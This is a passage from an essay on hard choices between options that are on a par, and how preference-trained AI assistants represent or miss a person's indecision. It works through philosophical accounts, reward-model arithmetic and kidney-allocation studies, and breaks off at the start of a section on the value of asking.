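| Incomparability | They don't compare at all | Reasons for each option, but no overall verdict |
| Parity | They are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal | A fourth verdict, "on a par" |

Chang argues that some choices stay hard even when the chooser knows everything relevant. Ignorance therefore may not fully explain Ana's difficulty, though it seems the natural explanation because she can't know how either life would turn out. Suppose you taste a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie and ask only which tastes better to you now. You may find that neither does. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but it may still not taste better than the sorbet. You are the authority on your own taste, so there is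 no further fact to discover.

Ana's case is less clear, because she has no such authority over how the move would affect her father. Chang replies that people can act without being certain that neither option is better, as long as they are confident enough. Someone who is fairly sure they turned off the kitchen lights, for example, doesn't need to go back and check. People need more confidence when the stakes are higher, so this reply is weaker for the move than for a choice of dessert.

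*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) calls the ignorance explanation a minority position, and illustrates the problem with a student of Jean-Paul Sartre. In wartime France, the student had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother, who needed him. He could have learned exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how his mother would manage without him, and still not known how to weigh one against the other. Even if one option were in fact better, Ana might never discover which, however well she reflected, and then she would have no considered preference for an assistant to predict.

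The philosopher John Broome favours *vagueness* as the explanation. Suppose the new job pays 10,000 a year more than Ana's present one, and the only other consideration is being near her father. There may be no exact amount of extra pay that would make up for living away from him, just as no exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else. Say that any figure from 5,000 to 15,000 is acceptable. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome calls each way of making a vague word precise a *sharpening*, so each of these figures gives a sharpening of "better". Taking the job is better if the figure is 7,000, but staying is better if it is 12,000. Because the sharpenings give different results, neither option is definitely better.

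On this view, the small-improvement argument fails because no sharpening makes all its premises true. On a sharpening at 7,000 or 12,000, one option is better, so step 1 is false. At exactly 10,000, the options are equal, but the extra 1,000 makes the job better, so step 3 is false. Vagueness also lets a raise strengthen the case for the job without making the job definitely better. When the extra pay goes from 10,000 to 11,000, the job is still better on every sharpening where it was better before, and it is now also better on those between 10,000 and 11,000.

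Broome once made a more ambitious argument. If the options could be on a par or incomparable, the boundary between salaries that left them so and salaries that made the job better would be vague. At a salary in the vague range, staying would definitely not be better than the job, but it would be unclear whether the job was better than staying. Broome held that the job is better in any such case, which would mean the boundary could not be vague.

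Broome now accepts a counterexample to his old principle from Luke Elson, who likes to holiday in large countries but doesn't care how large they are. Ireland is not large, and France is a borderline case. For Elson, Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but France is not definitely better than Ireland either, because it is not definitely large. Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* defends the vagueness view without using Broome's old principle.

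Raz thinks some options are *incomparable*, and that people can still choose between them rationally. If a pear and a banana are incomparable, wanting the pear is enough to make choosing it reasonable. Chang objects that if the desire was already relevant, it should have been included in the comparison, where it might have made the pear the better option, and using it again to choose counts it twice. If the desire wasn't relevant, Raz has replaced the original choice with one in which it is. Their underlying disagreement is about whether a rational choice needs a comparison at all. Raz thinks it is enough that you have a reason for an option and that no other option is better.

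Raz also suggests that refusing to compare can be part of a relationship. Someone who is offered a lot of money to leave their spouse for a month is usually indignant, and Raz thinks people who would put a price on companionship are not capable of it. Ana might also be indignant if her assistant worked out that her father's companionship was worth 10,000 a year.

Chang's own answer is *parity*. On her account, two options are on a par when the difference in value between them is greater than zero but favours neither. If one option were better, the difference would favour it, and if they were equal, the difference would be zero. The sorbet and the pie are both delicious but in very different ways, so the difference between them isn't zero, unlike the difference between the sorbet and itself. Similarly, two essays can both deserve a B, one for an original idea that it develops badly and the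 other for a sound account of familiar material.

Chang argues that such options are comparable by using a chain of small changes. If the salary of Ana's new job were cut a little at a time, the job would eventually be clearly worse than staying, and so certainly comparable to it. Chang thinks a small change in one respect cannot make comparable options incomparable, so the two must remain comparable as the salary rises gradually back to the original offer. But similar reasoning would prove that nobody is bald, since losing a single hair never seems to make someone bald.

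An assistant could hardly distinguish vagueness, incomparability and parity by watching Ana, because in all three cases she declines to rank the options, even with a small raise. But Chang argues in *Human in the Loop!* that parity rules out a coin toss, whereas nothing about the options themselves rules it out when they are uncertain, incomparable or vague. Ana's objection to the coin fits parity. However, Wang gives the example of choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona. Neither may be better, and they may not be equal, yet picking one at random seems entirely appropriate. So Ana may object to the coin because so much is at stake for her father, and if so, her objection doesn't show which explanation is right.

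### Several utility functions at once

Christiano's idealised person had to write down a single utility function, which gives every outcome a number. Such a function can't represent Ana's preferences if it has to treat "no preference" as "equally good". The job and staying would get the same score, and so would staying and the job with 1,000 more. The job would then score the same with or without the extra money, although she prefers the job with it. *Why Not Subagents?* makes the same point with pizza toppings.

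Economists can represent such preferences with a set of functions. Suppose Ana's reflections leave her with two ways of scoring her options, one giving more weight to her career and the other to her father.

| Option | Score with more weight on career | Score with more weight on father |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 6 | 7 |
| Take the job | 8 | 5 |
| Take the job with 1,000 more | 8.1 | 5.1 |
| Take the job and leave her father without help | 3 | 0 |

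Ana prefers one option to another if it scores at least as high on both functions and higher on at least one. She prefers the job with the extra 1,000 to the job without it, and she prefers every other option to leaving her father without help. But the job scores higher than staying on the first function and lower on the second, so she has no preference between them, even with the extra 1,000. If each further 1,000 added another 0.1 to both scores, a raise of 20,000 would bring the job level with staying on the second function and far ahead on the first, and she would then prefer the job.

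Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, proved a general version of this that also covers uncertain outcomes. Let p and q be lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. For a set U of utility functions, a person likes p at least as much as q exactly when

E[u(p)] ≥ E[u(q)] for every u in U,

where E[u(p)] is the average score of p's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The theorem has two main conditions. One is that mixing both lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, doesn't change which of them the person prefers. The other is that preferences don't reverse suddenly when the probabilities barely change. Under these conditions such a set always exists, even if the person can't rank every pair of lotteries.

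In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), the economist Robert Aumann also dropped the assumption that people can compare any two options, but he looked for a single function that agrees with all the preferences a person does have. Adding Ana's two scores gives such a function. The totals are 13 for staying, 13 for the job, 13.2 for the job with 1,000 more and 3 for leaving her father without help. This function agrees with everything Ana has settled, but it also counts the job and staying as equal and puts the job with 1,000 more above staying, and she accepts neither comparison. As Dubra and colleagues point out, nobody could recover her preferences from such a function, because it doesn't show which comparisons are hers.

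Other weights give other rankings. If the career score counts double, the job beats staying by 21 to 19, but if the score for her father counts double, staying wins by 20 to 18. Each result is an *admissible ranking*, a complete ranking consistent with everything Ana has settled. An assistant using any of them would never choose an option over an available one she prefers, but it would decide between the cities for her.

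The set can also yield a clear answer when its members rank the results of two options differently in every possible case. Suppose a coin toss will decide which city Ana lives in, and she must choose between two arrangements. In the first, she takes the job with 1,000 more if the coin lands heads, and stays with her present employer with 1,000 more if it lands tails. Staying with 1,000 more scores 6.1 and 7.1. In the second, she stays on heads and takes the job on tails, with no extra money in either case. However the coin lands, she has no preference between the two results. But the first arrangement has average scores of 7.1 and 6.1, and the second only 7 and 6, so she should prefer the first. The philosopher Caspar Hare, who devised the puzzle, also recommends the first arrangement.

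The set of functions doesn't explain why Ana can't rank the cities. Broome could read its members as sharpenings of "better", while someone who believes in incomparability could read them as separate values that don't yield a common ranking. The set also doesn't capture her objection to the coin. A toss between the job and staying would average 7 on one function and 6 on the other, which implies that she has no preference between the toss and either option.

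### Trading into something worse

Many decision theorists think a rational person must be able to rank any two options, because someone who can't may make a series of trades that leaves them worse off. Suppose on Thursday Ana turns down the job with an extra 1,000 in salary and decides to stay. On Friday the employer calls to say the extra money is gone but the original offer is still open, and she takes it. On neither day did she choose an option she thought was worse. Yet she ends up with the job at the lower salary when she could have had it at the higher one.

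If someone then let her pay a little to get the higher salary back, she could repeat the sequence. Economists call this a money pump. Gustafsson (2022) argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that money-pump arguments can defend every axiom of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty.

The threat is weaker for Ana than for someone whose preferences run in a circle. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A wants to make every trade, including the one that costs money. Ana has no preference between staying and the job, so her preferences don't push her to trade one for the other. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* distinguishes between an agent whose preferences force it into a sure loss and one that might merely accept a sure loss or miss a sure gain.

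Ana can protect herself against the loss by remembering what she has turned down. *There are no coherence theorems* proposes a policy of never choosing an option that you like less than one you have already refused. Ana refused the job with 1,000 more, so under this policy she would not take the original offer on Friday. She could still stay or accept a new offer with 2,000 more, and the policy doesn't require her to rank the cities.

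Memory alone won't keep Ana from missing a gain. Suppose she has accepted the original offer, and the employer will add 1,000 only if she first withdraws. If she always keeps what she has when she lacks a preference, she will never withdraw or get the money. She needs to compare whole plans to see that withdrawing and then accepting the better offer leaves her with a job that scores higher on both functions than her current one. The choice rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* considers the plans still open to an agent in this way, instead of one trade at a time.

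A comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that a rule like this may just complete the agent's preferences in another way. After Ana refuses the higher salary to stay, she also refuses the lower one, just as someone who preferred staying would. With enough offers, her behaviour might look like that of someone with a full ranking. But that ranking would come from her past choices, and someone with the same values could have ended up with a different one. The objection therefore doesn't show that she had a full ranking to begin with.

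Broome uses the trading problem to argue for vagueness. In his version, Sartre's student refuses a fairly safe route to Britain, then accepts a more dangerous one the next day. On his account, if less than 11,000 would make up for Ana leaving her father, she was wrong to refuse the better offer on Thursday. If it would take more than 10,000, she was wrong to accept the original one on Friday. Any figure meets at least one of these conditions, so she definitely made a mistake, although there may be no fact about which day she made it.

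If the options are on a par or incomparable, Broome thinks Ana may have done nothing wrong on either day, and he counts this against those views. But people sometimes lose something by changing their minds without having chosen irrationally. Believers in parity can say the same about Ana, and recommend the memory policy as a precaution.

An assistant could cause this loss if it answered the employer's messages one at a time and picked any reply that Ana would find acceptable. To avoid this, it would need to keep a record of the offers it had refused for her.

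### Making a reason by committing to it

On Chang's view, Ana can still conclude that she should stay, even if she has no more facts to learn and her existing reasons don't settle the matter. Chang thinks reasons have two sources. *Given reasons* come from facts about the options or from what a person desires, and *will-based reasons* come from the person's own commitment. When the given reasons are on a par, a person can create a new reason to choose one option by committing to some feature of it.

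Ana already has a given reason to stay, which is that she could be there for her father's ordinary days. That reason is on a par with her reasons for taking the job. If she commits herself to being there, the same fact also becomes a will-based reason, and she may then have more reason to stay than to go. Another woman with the same options and given reasons could commit herself to the work and have more reason to leave. In Chang's view, choices like these make people into the particular agents they are.

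A commitment in this sense differs from a promise, because nobody else needs to accept it and Ana can withdraw it the next moment. Ana can also decide without committing. She might stay because Friday has arrived and staying is less trouble. Chang calls this *drifting*, and she thinks it is rational but creates no new reason. Committing herself to her career cannot make it right for Ana to leave her father without help, because her given reasons already rule that out.

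Commitment could also protect Ana from the trading problem. If she commits to her father on Thursday, staying may become better than the job with 1,000 more, and so better than the original offer. Broome accepts this as a partial solution. But people can drift instead of committing, and the values they create for themselves may also conflict. Ana could commit to both her father and her profession and still be undecided.

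Chang lets one fact count twice, so her account is open to an objection much like the one she makes to Raz. She answers that the fact's two appearances are separate reasons because they have different sources. Someone who doubts that willing can create reasons is unlikely to accept this. But even if willing can't create reasons, people may be able to deliberate their way from no preference to a preference without learning anything new. Wang, who criticises how Chang applies her theory to AI, agrees that they can. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz explains this another way, defining two options as on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. Ana could then form either preference without making a mistake. On any of these accounts, there is no ranking of the two cities for an assistant to discover until Ana forms one.

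### Predicting a commitment

A commitment is something a person does, and people who know someone well can often predict what she will do. Ana has put her family first in every large decision, so her assistant might be 95% sure that she will commit herself to her father by Friday. If it is right, the assistant seems to have found the reason beforehand after all.

Michael Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports that Chang, in a February 2025 talk at Oxford, accepted that machines can predict how we would commit. She added that unless the person actually commits, the machine's values and the person's will differ. Friends may be certain in May that a couple will marry in June, but the couple are not yet married. Similarly, the assistant can know on Tuesday that Ana will have a new reason on Friday, but she doesn't have it yet. If the employer withdraws the offer on Wednesday and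 she never commits, she will never have that reason.

This answers the objection about reasons, but the objection still raises a problem for the definition of a considered preference, which depends on what counts as reflection. If reflection includes making commitments, Ana has a definite considered preference for staying, and the assistant has predicted it. If reflection ends once she has weighed the reasons she already has, she has no considered preference between the cities. Whoever writes the idealisation procedure must choose where it stops, and Ana's reasons don't determine that choice.

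A 95% prediction may also be rare. On Chang's theory, the given reasons favour neither commitment, so any prediction has to rely on something else, such as Ana's habits or her mood on Friday. Where small events decide which commitment she makes, the choice is path dependent, and even a perfect description of her reasons would not determine the outcome.

In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interviewer suggested to Chang that an AI that ignores parity would go wrong only in hard cases and decide well in easy ones, which make up most decisions. Chang disagreed, and compared the machine to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, spouse and city. Their choices may not be bad, but a child who goes along with all of them becomes the person the parents had in mind. This would be true even if the parents correctly guessed what the child would have chosen.

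The comparison is persuasive about a lifetime of such choices but less so about a single one. By Chang's account, a commitment needn't depend on anything the person did before. If the assistant accepted the job for Ana, she could commit to the new city after arriving and would then have a will-based reason to be there. She could do the same at home if the assistant declined the job. Her later contentment would therefore be poor evidence that the assistant had predicted her correctly, because she might have been just as content with the other choice.

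## How preference data hides indecision

If Ana has no ranking of the two cities, an assistant that learns from her choices should learn that she has none. Ordinary preference data makes this difficult because it records which of two options a person picked, so Ana has to pick one even when she prefers neither. The reward model then turns her picks into scores that rank the options.

### How a toss-up becomes a ranking

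Suppose Ana answers 300 questions over several weeks, each with only two buttons. In 100 of them, she chooses between the job and staying. In another 100, she makes the same choice, but the job pays 1,000 more. In the last 100, she chooses between the job at the higher salary and the job at the lower one. She has no preference between staying and the job at either salary, so she picks staying half the time in each of the first two sets. In the last set, she picks the higher salary 99 times and the lower one once by mistake.

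A reward model that uses the Bradley–Terry formula has to give each of the three options a single score. In the fit with the lowest average penalty, the wins that the formula predicts for each option add up to the wins it actually had. Staying won exactly half of its comparisons, which can happen only if its score is halfway between the scores of the two job offers. Let d be the distance from staying to either of them. The better-paid job won 50% of its comparisons with staying and 99% of those with the original job, so

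1 / (1 + exp(−d)) + 1 / (1 + exp(−2d)) = 0.50 + 0.99.

The solution is about 0.74, which gives these predictions:

| Comparison | Ana's picks | Prediction of the best fit |
|---|---|---|
| Job with 1,000 more over staying | 50% | 68% |
| Job over staying | 50% | 32% |
| Job with 1,000 more over job | 99% | 81% |

The fit ranks staying above the original job and the better-paid job above staying, but Ana has neither preference. A system that picks the option with the highest score will therefore always choose staying when the job is at the original salary, and always choose the job when it pays 1,000 a year more.

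Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to its starting point, but this may not help much. A model that starts out equally likely to recommend either option will, after training, recommend the better-paid job exp(0.74/β) times as often as staying, where β is the weight of the penalty. If β is 0.1, the ratio is about 1,600.

More data of the same kind wouldn't help either, since three million answers in these proportions would give the same scores. A developer with 100 answers for each pair could at least notice that the model predicts 68% for a pair where Ana chose each option half the time. If each pair appears only once in the data, the developer can't see that her choices were evenly split.

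Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that a person forced to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to the system that learns from her, because she may choose differently when the same pair comes up again. This could make matters worse for Ana, because in the kind of model they study, an assistant has less reason to leave decisions to someone whose choices look like mistakes.

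### What happens when people can flip a coin

The example assumes that an undecided person picks at random. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) tested that assumption with 15 hypothetical choices between two patients who needed the same kidney. Participants knew only the patients' ages, how much they drank and how many young dependents they had. One group of 62 people could give the kidney to either patient or flip a coin, while another group of 60 had to choose a patient.

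In every question, both groups gave more votes to the same patient, labeled the majority patient in the table. The table shows the total votes over all 15 questions.

| Votes | Majority patient | Minority patient | Coin flip | Majority patient's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin available | 581 | 74 | 275 | |
| The same votes, with coin flips dropped | 581 | 74 | | 88.7% |
| The same votes, with coin flips split evenly | 718.5 | 211.5 | | 77.3% |
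| No coin available | 751 | 149 | | 83.4% |

Dropping the coin flips assumes that undecided people, when they had to choose, divided in the same way as everyone else. Splitting them evenly between the patients assumes that undecided people then picked at random. McElfresh and colleagues tested both assumptions against the forced votes and rejected them (p < 0.01). Their test treats all the votes as independent, although each person cast 15, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value implies. About 71% of the coin flips would have to go to the majority patient to reproduce the forced result. Many undecided people apparently leaned towards one patient, but not strongly enough to choose that patient when they could avoid choosing.

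Some questions show this much more clearly than the totals. In the tenth, 35 of the 62 people who could flip a coin did so, 22 chose one patient and 5 chose the other. Among those who had to choose, the vote was 54 to 6 for the same patient. A reward model trained on the forced answers would predict that 90% of people prefer that patient, when more than half would rather not choose. McElfresh and colleagues describe a possible reason. When two patients differed only in that one had three drinks a week and the other four, people who had to choose overwhelmingly favoured the lighter drinker, but most of those who could flip a coin did.

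Forced answers can therefore hide indecision in two ways. Ana might pick at random, in which case her answers will vary and asking again may expose the problem. Or she might settle every comparison with a minor consideration, such as not having to pack. She would then choose to stay every time. A reward model would learn a strong, steady preference that she doesn't have, and repeating the question would only increase the model's confidence in it.

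A coin flip is also an imperfect measure of indecision. Someone may choose it because a lottery seems fair, or to avoid responsibility for a death. Ana is undecided but would find a coin toss offensive, so she might have chosen a patient in this experiment. A button marked "I can't choose" would have come closer to recording what an assistant needs to know.

### Why people were undecided

In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues compared several explanations of indecision. They gave 132 people 40 random pairs of patients each, with the coin available, and left out the 26 who never used it. Each explanation assigns a score to choosing patient A, choosing patient B and remaining undecided. The probability of an answer r is

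P(r) = exp(S_r) / [exp(S_A) + exp(S_B) + exp(S_0)],

where S_0 is the score for indecision. In the table, u is the value a person places on a patient, and λ is a threshold that differs from person to person. The score for choosing B is the same as the score for choosing A with the patients swapped.

| When the person is undecided | Score for choosing A | Score for indecision | People it fitted best (of 106) | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
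|---|---|---|---|---|
| The difference is small | u(A) − u(B) | λ | 29 | 43% |
| The difference is large | u(A) − u(B) | 2 × size of the difference − λ | 11 | 41% |
| Both options are poor | u(A) | λ | 8 | 41% |
| Both options are good | u(A) | 2 × the lower of u(A) and u(B) − λ | 22 | 44% |
| The features conflict | A's smallest advantage on any feature | λ | 0 | 39% |

The last column gives the median fit on answers held back for testing, expressed as a probability. Guessing would give 33%. After seeing 20 answers from each person, all five explanations predicted individual answers only slightly better than chance. A small neural network was the best fit for 30 people but did worse than guessing for the typical person. The standard formula without a rule for indecision was the best fit for only five. The results are good evidence that people are undecided for different reasons, but they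 only weakly indicate the reason in any one case.

The conflict rule looks closest to Ana's situation, but it wasn't the best fit for any participant. It is a very demanding way to model conflict, because when λ is zero, a person who follows it is undecided unless one patient is better on age, drinking and dependents all at once, which is rare among random pairs. Ana's two ways of scoring her options both combine her career with her father and differ only in how much weight they give to each. McElfresh and colleagues didn't test a rule like that, so the conflict rule's poor fit isn't evidence against one.

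They also fitted the rules to another 132 people who saw the same pairs without the coin. The small-difference rule gave the actual answer a typical probability of about 63%, compared with 58% for the standard formula, so forced answers carry some trace of indecision. But the large-difference rule, which makes the opposite assumption about when people can't decide, did just as well, so the forced answers showed little about which kind of indecision produced them.

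### The same choice on ten days

Repeating a question might expose people who pick differently each time. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose which patient should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The larger of their two studies has results for 52 people. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them appeared twice in every session, with the order of patients and features shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise.

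Three of the six comparisons were easy, and people made their usual choice at least 99% of the time. On the other three, which divided the participants, people went against their own usual choice 12–14% of the time. Only five of the 52 participants chose the same way every time on every repeated comparison. In the smaller study, with 19 people, the one comparison that really divided participants had a reversal rate of about 10%.

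Haste doesn't seem to explain the reversals. In one of the difficult comparisons, answers that went against a person's usual choice took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the others. People were also less consistent when a model fitted to all their answers placed the two patients close together. A developer learns most about where a person draws the line from close cases, so a system like Blair's reflective dialogue seeks them out, but people's answers to these cases are also the least reliable.

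Boerstler and colleagues then fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible comparisons, while models of two different people agreed on about 73%. Models of a simulated person who followed a fixed rule agreed on only 89%, because a session contains too few answers to determine the rule exactly. More than half of the disagreement between models of the same person could therefore come from the fitting. The rest suggests that people weighed the features differently from one day to the next.

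*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, found similar results in 404 people over three to five sessions. Participants changed their answers to repeated questions 6–20% of the time, more often when the features conflicted. A Bradley–Terry model's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for people whose answers and fitted models were both stable. Some participants relied more and more on the feature they cared about most. Others kept weighing many features in the same way but still gave inconsistent answers, and a large group kept changing how much weight they gave each feature.

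Keswani and colleagues could not tell from people's choices whether someone had simplified their rule because they had thought about it or because they were tired. An assistant should follow the change only if it came from thought. Interviews can help because they reveal doubts and changes of mind that a record of choices would miss. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), some participants, when asked to explain themselves, changed their minds about whether dependents should matter. Others wanted more information before making a firm judgement.

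### Do language models choose the coin?

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gave similar kidney choices to language models. It tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, three versions of Gemini (1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro), DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The models very rarely chose a coin flip when one was available. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but still much less than people did. Replacing the coin with statements such as "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information" changed the rate of indecision for some models, but it remained rare under every wording.

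In these tests, the models made the choice themselves. Predicting when a person would be undecided is closer to what Ana's assistant has to do. Dickerson and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning four smaller models on the answers that McElfresh and colleagues had collected. They trained the models on the first 30 answers from each of 132 people (3,960 decisions) and tested them on each person's last ten. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the best model, Qwen 3 14B, from 45% to 66% when the coin was available, about the same as a simple neural network trained on the same data.

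None of the four models predicted any coin flips before fine-tuning, and afterwards they predicted many. But over 60% of these predictions were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and the models missed over 75% of the coin flips people made. In the first study by McElfresh and colleagues, people flipped the coin 30% of the time. If the rate was similar here, about 70% of coin flips predicted at random would be wrong, so fine-tuning may have taught the models how often people are undecided but not much about which cases leave them undecided.

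The setup made the task harder than it would be for Ana's assistant. The training examples described the patients but not the person deciding, and different people are undecided about different pairs. A model with a long record of one person's answers might do better.

*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) reports how often newer models refused to answer moral questions or gave an invalid answer. The rate was below 0.5% for Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek-V3.2, and ranged from zero to 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, depending on the question. These figures show only that most of these models seldom decline to pick, because refusing to answer is different from choosing an undecided option.

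*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested models that predicted a human judgement, such as which of two films a viewer would rate more highly, then either acted on the prediction or handed the decision to a person. Models with the same information about their accuracy differed greatly in how readily they handed decisions over. Qwen3.5-9B acted more often than not once that accuracy reached about 56%, while Llama 4 Maverick did so only from about 92%. A model may also hand over a decision because it has low confidence in its prediction, even when the person has a clear view. A high handover rate is therefore weak evidence that a model has detected a person's indecision. None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026.

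### Wang's identification problem

Wang argues that better training data wouldn't be enough, because systems built to find the best option cannot identify hard choices. A hard choice here is one between incommensurable options, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. Wang thinks both of the main ways engineers build agents with several objectives have this limitation.

One way to handle several objectives is to weight them and add them up. The totals, like Christiano's utility function, can't represent the lack of a ranking. The other way, Pareto optimisation, keeps the objectives separate and discards an option only if another is better on at least one objective and no worse on any other. It would keep both of Ana's cities, since one is better for her career and the other for her father.

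However, Wang points out that two options can both be Pareto optimal even when the choice between them isn't hard. If one objective is saving lives and the other is having cake, preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake are both Pareto optimal, but nobody finds that choice hard. The same can happen with equally good options. A shopper might be equally happy with three apples and four oranges or with one apple and seven oranges, and neither basket has more of both fruits. Pareto optimisation therefore doesn't distinguish hard choices from clear preferences or ties.

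If a system divides its probability evenly between the options, that doesn't show the person is undecided. The system may not know what the person prefers, or the person may value the options equally. A system that learns from choices has a similar problem, because the data doesn't show how each choice was made. If someone picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday, the record is the same whether they preferred Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily, or were undecided at first and then formed a preference by thinking further.

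Language models can describe a choice as hard, but Wang thinks they are imitating someone who decides, without weighing options of their own. He accepts that a model could in principle learn to predict which choices people find incommensurable. He doubts that this would work in practice, because few people know the concept, and the people labeling the choices would have to distinguish it reliably from a tie and from not knowing enough. Experts could provide the labels, but a small group of experts wouldn't represent everyone else.

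The argument works against an ordinary reward model, as Ana's 300 answers show, but it is less clear that it works against methods that record more than which response a person preferred.

### Learning from ties

The simplest addition is a button for "no preference". Statisticians extended the Bradley–Terry model to cover ties decades ago, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) applies two such extensions to language models. In the one that Davidson proposed in 1970, the probability of a tie between A and B is

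P(tie) = c / (c + exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2)),

where d is the difference between their scores and c controls how common ties are. Ties are most likely when the scores are equal, and they become rarer as the difference grows. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports that reward models also benefit from a version of this formula, but leaves training on ties labelled by people to future work.

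A tie button would have prevented some of the damage in Ana's example, because she would not have had to pick at random. But the formula still places every option on a single scale, and her preferences don't fit on one. Suppose she clearly prefers the job with an extra 1,000 to the original job, and the job with an extra 2,000 to the job with an extra 1,000, but is undecided between staying and each of the three. If each clear preference is a gap of g on the scale, the highest and lowest offers are 2g apart, so staying must be at least g away from one of them. The formula then predicts a preference between staying and that offer at least as clear as her preference for an extra 1,000, even though she is undecided between them. The small-difference rule from the kidney study fails in the same way.

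A system can also learn from a partial ranking, in which some pairs have no order. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) gives a method for systems that learn tasks from human feedback. People can leave pairs unranked, but the method fits a single reward function to the comparisons they do make, and that function ranks the other pairs too. Like Aumann's single function, it can match every preference Ana has settled and still rank the cities she is undecided between.

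### Learning several rewards at once

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) note in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* that developers commonly discard a comparison when a person can't choose. They argue that this throws away useful information, because the person's indecision shows where their objectives conflict. In the paper's method, people can answer that they prefer the first option, prefer the second, find the two equal or can't compare them. The system learns several reward scores for each option from these answers.

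With two scores, let x and y be the first option's advantages over the second on each of them. Each of the four answers then gets a number:

- prefer the first: (x + y)/2
- prefer the second: −(x + y)/2
- equal: α
- can't compare: γ|x − y|/√2 + β

An answer with a higher number is more likely, following the same exponential rule as in the kidney models. The constants α and β reflect how readily the person gives the last two answers, and γ reflects how sensitive the person is to conflict. The number for "can't compare" grows when the two scores point in opposite directions.

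The table illustrates this with Ana's earlier career and father scores, multiplied by 50 so that a small raise makes a visible difference. It uses α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5.

| Comparison | Career advantage (x) | Father advantage (y) | Prefer the first | Equal | Can't compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job with 1,000 more, against job | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Job, against staying | 100 | −100 | 0 | 1 | 71 |
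| Job with 1,000 more, against staying | 105 | −95 | 5 | 1 | 71 |
| Job with 20,000 more, against staying | 200 | 0 | 100 | 1 | 71 |

The model predicts that Ana will prefer the higher salary but won't be able to compare the job with staying, and that a large raise would settle that comparison but a small one wouldn't. No single scale could reproduce this pattern over a series of small raises. The model also avoids the problem with the Holocaust and the cake, because an overwhelming advantage on one objective outweighs a trivial loss on the other. For example, if x is 100 and y is −1, "prefer the first" gets about 50 and "can't compare" gets about 36.

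Wang is therefore right that adding up objectives and listing Pareto-optimal options can't identify a hard choice, but a learning system can still do so. It can fit a model like this one to Ana's answers and predict, before any search for the best option, that she will be undecided.

This approach has serious practical limits, though. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that treats the four answers properly can have a convex penalty. A fitting procedure can reliably find the lowest point of a convex penalty, but without convexity it may settle on scores that are not the best available. The designers must also decide in advance how many objectives there are. Two might be too few for Ana if she also cares about her friends.

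The results are mathematical, so they don't show whether people would use the labels correctly, which was Wang's question. Drago and colleagues acknowledge that a person may answer "can't compare" because the question is ambiguous or information is missing, but their model covers only answers that come from a real conflict. Ana, for example, might give that answer both before opening the employer's message, when she lacks information, and after a month of thought.

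Ana doesn't need to know the word "incommensurable" if the assistant can ask a follow-up question. When she says that she can't choose, it could add a small raise to the job and ask again, as in the small-improvement argument. Her answer would separate a tie from a hard choice, but it wouldn't show whether she can't choose because she lacks information. The assistant would have to ask about that separately, or give her the information and see whether her answer changes.

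### Several reward models and a unanimity rule

Wang proposes a conceptual, untested solution in which an agent has several reward models, each with slightly different weights for the person's objectives. If every model ranks the same option highest, the agent treats it as preferred. If every model scores the options equally, the agent treats them as tied. If the models' rankings differ, it treats the choice as hard. A small raise usually won't make all the rankings match, so the agent would pass the small-improvement test.

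Each model in this group is an ordinary optimiser, which suggests that the identification problem comes from using a single ranking, not from optimisation in general. But the proposal depends on where the different weights come from. Developers often train several copies of a reward model on the same data and use their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. If they did this with Ana's 300 forced answers, the copies might disagree at first, but with enough answers they would approach the same fit and all rank the better-paid job above staying. The unanimity rule would then report a clear preference.

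The weights should instead represent trade-offs that Ana herself finds reasonable. She might accept counting her career twice as heavily as her father, or the reverse. As before, the first weights favour the job and the second favour staying. An extra 1,000 a year adds only 0.3 to the job's total under either set of weights, so the two models still rank the options differently.

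## When a model should act, ask or wait

Suppose that by Wednesday evening Ana's assistant has learned that she can't rank the two cities. The employer's offer still lapses at five o'clock on Friday. The assistant could send the acceptance letter, ask her again, or leave the letter in her drafts. If the letter is still there when the offer lapses, Ana will have turned down the job. The assistant needs a rule for serving someone who is undecided that works even when time runs out.

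### What an answer is worth

Many proposals treat a question as a way of buying information. The *value of asking* is the expected improvement in the outcome from hearing the person's answer before acting:

value of asking = E[max U] − max E[U].

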